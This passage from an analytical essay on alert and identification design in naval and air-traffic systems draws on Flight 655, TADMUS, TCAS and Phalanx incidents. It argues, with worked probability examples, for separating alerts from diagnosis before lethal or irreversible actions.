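Results are mixed for tasks closer to military use. Du and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands in which participants used an imperfect aid to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but its other answer, "unknown", could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral. A missing IFF reply poses a similar problem. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew how often "unknown" meant an enemy. But in a 2017 experiment with simulated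 sonar, rings showing how likely each return was to be a target did not improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

These were all laboratory tasks with frequent targets. The results suggest that operators can use a correct predictive value, but a ship's crew in a new area would have to estimate it, and a wrong figure of 80% could be worse than none.

### Matching the interruption to the urgency

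Around 2000, the US Navy was developing the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a console with several screens, speech and directional sound. The Navy wanted a future destroyer to have a crew of 95, nearly 80% fewer than on an existing class, so each person would have to supervise more automation. In *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems*, Obermayer and Nugent proposed five levels of interruption for the console.

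| Level | Demand on the operator | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Drop everything until he has responded | Urgent, well-practised sound and a window that blocks other work |
| II | Partly interrupt his work and respond soon | A similar sound and window |
| III | Pay full attention, with ample time to respond | Flashing border or menu bar |
| IV | Decide whether and when to respond | Quiet sound and an icon |
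| V | Consult it if needed | Icon in a fixed place |

Obermayer and Nugent also wanted to send each alert only to the people who needed it and to raise its level if those people took too long to respond. They found plenty of research on making an alert noticeable, but much less on limiting the disruption to other work. That imbalance may partly explain why designers so often respond to a missed alert by making alerts louder.

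Obermayer and Nugent's scheme sorts alerts by how urgent they are and how much they should interrupt, but not by how likely they are to be true. Two alerts that each warn of a missile 30 seconds away get the same level, even if one is right 90% of the time and the other 9%. Obermayer and Nugent also advise designers that when an alert requires action, the window for taking that action should open with it. This saves time when restarting a pump, but when the action is firing a missile, the open window suggests that the diagnosis is already complete. They wrote that nobody had yet used or tested the designs extensively.

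The US Federal Aviation Administration has funded similar work for air traffic control. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, propose four priorities, from immediate danger, such as an occupied runway, down to equipment failures. Controllers and designers then score each alert on 15 separate properties. These include how noticeable the alert should be and how accurate and reliable controllers think it is, so a team using this method has to consider salience and reliability separately.

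One existing American tool uses likelihood to decide when to alert. The conflict probe in centres that handle cruising aircraft predicts conflicts from flight paths and routes. The warning time falls linearly with the calculated probability, from 20 minutes for a certain conflict to 15 minutes at 50% and 10 minutes for a very unlikely one. Many unlikely conflicts should disappear before the alert is due, as pilots turn or level off. The controller gets fewer needless alerts and still has at least 10 minutes to act, but the method only works for threats that are predictable well in advance.

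Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin tested their scoring method by designing a wind-shear alarm with a small group of controllers, and found that a larger sample of controllers made similar choices. This shows that the small group was representative, but not that controllers respond better to the alarm, since people may prefer a design that doesn't improve their performance. Alerts that change with the danger have reduced skids in tests of collision warnings for cars, but air traffic control had not adopted such alerts when the handbook was published.

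### Evidence for and against an identification

After the loss of Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Admiral Crowe had asked in 1988 for a way to separate crucial information from other data, and TADMUS tried to build one. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced officers using their existing systems in intense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, and concluded that those systems served the officers poorly.

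The prototype had six parts and supported two ways of reaching a diagnosis. An officer may recognise a pattern he has met before, such as an airliner climbing out of an airport. If nothing familiar fits, he has to build an explanation that accounts for all the evidence. To support this second approach, the prototype set out the evidence for and against an assessment.

For Flight 655, such a display could have listed the military code and the take-off from a joint military airport on one side, and the civilian code and steady climb on the other. An officer would have had to compare the two explanations, which the students in Tversky's coin experiments mostly failed to do.

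This kind of display can mislead if people count the entries. The supervisor's announcement, the label on the screen and the air adviser's report to the task force commander would have appeared as three entries under "F-14", though all three rested largely on the same IFF reply. The display should group entries that share a source and show how strongly each one favours one explanation over the other.

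Morrison and colleagues then tested eight expert Navy teams, with the current system alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results are promising, but eight teams is a small sample, and because all six parts were tested together, the improvement may not have come from the evidence display. The measures are also incomplete, since fewer clarifying messages could mean that team members understood the situation better or that they questioned each other less. More defensive actions are an improvement only if the threats are real. Because the programme began after an airliner was shot down, the most important measure would be whether teams threatened or fired on harmless aircraft less often.

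### Failed sensors and second sources

Both the Navy and the air traffic schemes would make most equipment faults inconspicuous. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin give a radar outage the lowest of their four priorities. Obermayer and Nugent suggest level V for equipment that keeps switching between working and not working, so that operators can look up its status when they need it instead of being interrupted each time it changes. But Gettysburg's IFF had this kind of intermittent fault, and the watch had no reason to look up its status because they believed it was working.

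The fault becomes urgent when someone is about to rely on a missing reply, so a better place to show it is beside that evidence. Instead of "no IFF reply", the display could read "no IFF reply; 6 of 9 known friendly aircraft answering". With a third of the friendly aircraft silent, a missing reply is only three times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If all nine were answering, a missing reply would be much stronger evidence of an enemy. The sample is small, but the operator would at least know that something was wrong.

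Old data needs similar treatment. A display can show the age of an altitude reading, or the date somebody last compared a target's database entry with a satellite image. At Minab, a planner who saw a date from before the wall around the school was built might have asked for a new image. But if most of the entries were old, he might also have learned to ignore the dates.

Crews also need to pass on this information when they change over. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend that when someone silences an alert or changes its settings, the next controller should be able to check its status easily. The same rule for sensor faults would have addressed one of the clearest failures aboard Gettysburg. The argument for these displays comes mostly from accidents that happened without them, and those accidents can't show how often a busy crew would read the displays.

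A procedure can also require a second source before anyone enters an identity, much as missile-warning centres do before they accept a warning. Under such a rule, a warship operator who saw one military code could enter the code, but could enter "F-14" only if a different sensor supported that identification.

It matters how a rule defines a second source. Several men on Vincennes believed that the ship's intelligence room had also reported an F-14. Their belief would have counted as the second source under a loose rule, but not under one that required a recorded sensor reading. Two people reading the same console shouldn't count as two sources either.

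The drawback of such a rule is that a real fighter can keep its radar and transponder off, so the ship might have only one source and leave the aircraft as "unknown" for longer. The captain could still fire in self-defence, because the rule controls only the label. For the same reason, it wouldn't have stopped Gettysburg's crew, who fired at jets that their screens showed as "unknown".

### One contact under two designs

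Suppose an aircraft is 40 nautical miles from a cruiser and flying towards it at 420 knots, or seven miles a minute. It is an airliner, but the ship's IFF receiver misses half of all replies. Before anyone considers the missing reply, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 1 to 10.

In a combined design, the software assumes that IFF is working and that a missing reply is 50 times as likely from an enemy, so it multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 50, to 5 to 1. The symbol turns red, a buzzer sounds, and the console shows "HOSTILE 83%" beside an "Engage" button. The operator reports a hostile aircraft, and the officer beside him sees the same label on his own screen. Within about ten seconds, the officer is ready to approve a missile. Their agreement is based on a single missing reply, which produced the alert, the identity and the recommendation.

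The next table shows how a design that separates alerting from diagnosis would handle the same aircraft. The likelihood ratios are invented, and the calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent.

| Time | What the operator sees | What he does | Probability that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Amber symbol and one tone: "Closing, no IFF reply" | Finishes his entry and selects the track | 9%, before counting the missing reply |
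| 8 seconds | "5 of 10 known friendly aircraft answering" | Treats the missing reply as only twice as likely from an enemy | 17% |
| 15 seconds | Three minutes of steady climb, five times as common among harmless aircraft | Compares "attacker" with "airliner" | 4% |
| 25 seconds | No answer to a radio warning, twice as likely from an attacker | Notes it and keeps calling | 7% |
| 45 seconds | Identity panel asking for two sources | Leaves the label as "unknown, possibly an airliner" | 7% |

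The officer responsible for weapons now has a track about 35 miles away and an account of the evidence. He can assign a weapon in case the aircraft dives, but he has no good reason to fire. Someone else on the ship can also see why the operator chose the label and can correct him.

If the aircraft had been diving, and a dive was five times as common among attackers, the same steps would have raised the probability to 67%. The crew would have reached this figure 35 seconds later than with the combined design, and the aircraft would have covered about four miles in that time. With five minutes left, that short delay would be worth accepting to avoid the first mistake. If the radar had first detected the aircraft at eight miles, it would have been only 69 seconds away, and the separated steps would have taken 45 of those seconds.

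The separated design could also allow the mistake that Vincennes's crew made. If the operator announces "no IFF, probably hostile" over a voice circuit, others may accept that identification before anyone has checked the altitude. The identity panel can't prevent this, so crews would need to practise reporting what a sensor detected separately from what they think it means.

### Lost seconds and extra work

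Separating an alert from its meaning slows people's responses but can reduce mistakes. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a 1999 driving experiment by Graham in which drivers reacted faster to sounds that suggested their meaning than to conventional warnings, but also braked more often when no collision was imminent.

Extra steps also take work, and people may carry them out without thinking. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside a directive had no detectable effect on errors. A second button saying "Confirm identity" would probably do no better if the operator had nothing new to look at. In the chemical-plant experiment, people with the simple alarm checked nearly everything and completed fewer orders as a result. A crew with dozens of contacts can't spend 45 seconds on each, so a separated design needs good ranking and enough people, or it will move the overload from alerting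 to diagnosis.

### Where joining the alert and the instruction works

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that gives the pilot an instruction such as "Climb" or "Descend". The pilot doesn't need to know what the other aircraft is, because any aircraft on a collision course calls for the same response. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio, so one crew climbs while the other descends. If the warning was unnecessary, the aircraft can return to its previous altitude.

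TCAS normally gives a traffic advisory first, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger remains some seconds later, it gives an instruction, which the crew should follow without waiting for a diagnosis. An additional human judgement made the system more dangerous in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. A Russian crew had followed a controller's order to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the other aircraft was descending as its own TCAS had instructed.

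A warning system at American airports works in a similar way. When something is on the runway, it can announce "Go Around!", an instruction to abandon the landing, climb away and try again. However, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a report to a national safety database which suggests that false alarms from such equipment may make controllers less responsive to other alerts.

Close-in ship defence is a harder case because its response is lethal. The Phalanx gun, which Stark's crew had left in stand-by, can fire without waiting for a person. A missile flying at 600 knots covers the last nautical mile in six seconds, so a crew that began discussing what it was at that distance would have no time to shoot it down. In January 2024, the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away.

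Much of the gun's predictive value comes from keeping friendly aircraft out of its way. Few harmless things fly very fast towards a warship at close range, and a crew can set the gun to automatic only when an attack is likely. Friendly aircraft lose this protection when those conditions don't hold. During an exercise in 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to fire at a target towed by an American aircraft and hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. A separate identity check might have prevented this accident, but in a real attack it could have led to the loss of the ship.

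### When to join and when to separate

The choice depends on how likely the alert is to be true, how useful a check would be, and how much harm the delay and a mistaken response would do. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is real once the alert has sounded, and *r* the share of false alarms that a check would catch. Let *d* be the added chance that a real threat succeeds because the check delays the response or leads the crew to dismiss the threat. As before, C(FA) is the loss from acting on a false alarm and C(miss) is the loss if a real threat succeeds.

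Checking first avoids an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *r* × C(FA), and adds an expected loss of *q* × *d* × C(miss). Acting at once is therefore better when:

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (*r* / *d*) × [C(FA) / C(miss)]

The table applies this using invented figures and assumes a check that catches 90% of false alarms. In the first three rows, a mistaken shot is as bad as a successful attack. In the last row, a needless climb is one ten-thousandth as bad as a collision.

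| Situation | Added chance that a real threat succeeds | Act at once if the alert's probability of being true exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Distant aircraft, several minutes available | 1% | 98.9% |
| Aircraft about a minute away | 10% | 90% |
| Missile a few seconds away | 90% | 50% |
| Airliner on a collision course | 20% | 0.045% |

The warship's alert is true 9% of the time, far below the level needed for an immediate shot in any of the first three situations. Even a ship with only a few seconds to act needs a much better detector, or much emptier airspace, before it should link the alert to a weapon. The collision-avoidance instruction is worth obeying immediately even if it is wrong almost every time, provided pilots keep obeying it.

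A shortage of time is therefore a poor reason on its own to tie an alert directly to an action, although it often makes a check impossible. A better reason is that the action is reversible and would do little harm if the alert were false. A ship could let the same uncertain alert trigger a prepared radio warning or the arming of its decoy launchers, and still decide separately whether to fire. Arming Stark's launchers earlier would have harmed nobody. Even a reversible action can alarm an enemy, though, as American bombers might have done in 1980 by starting their engines.

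One ship or battery may need both designs on the same day. A ballistic missile can leave too little time for a separate diagnosis, while an aircraft 40 miles away usually leaves plenty. Designers could therefore limit the automatic response to the threats that require it, and let crews set it separately for each kind of threat. The console must then show clearly which setting is active. Such a display could have helped the officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003.
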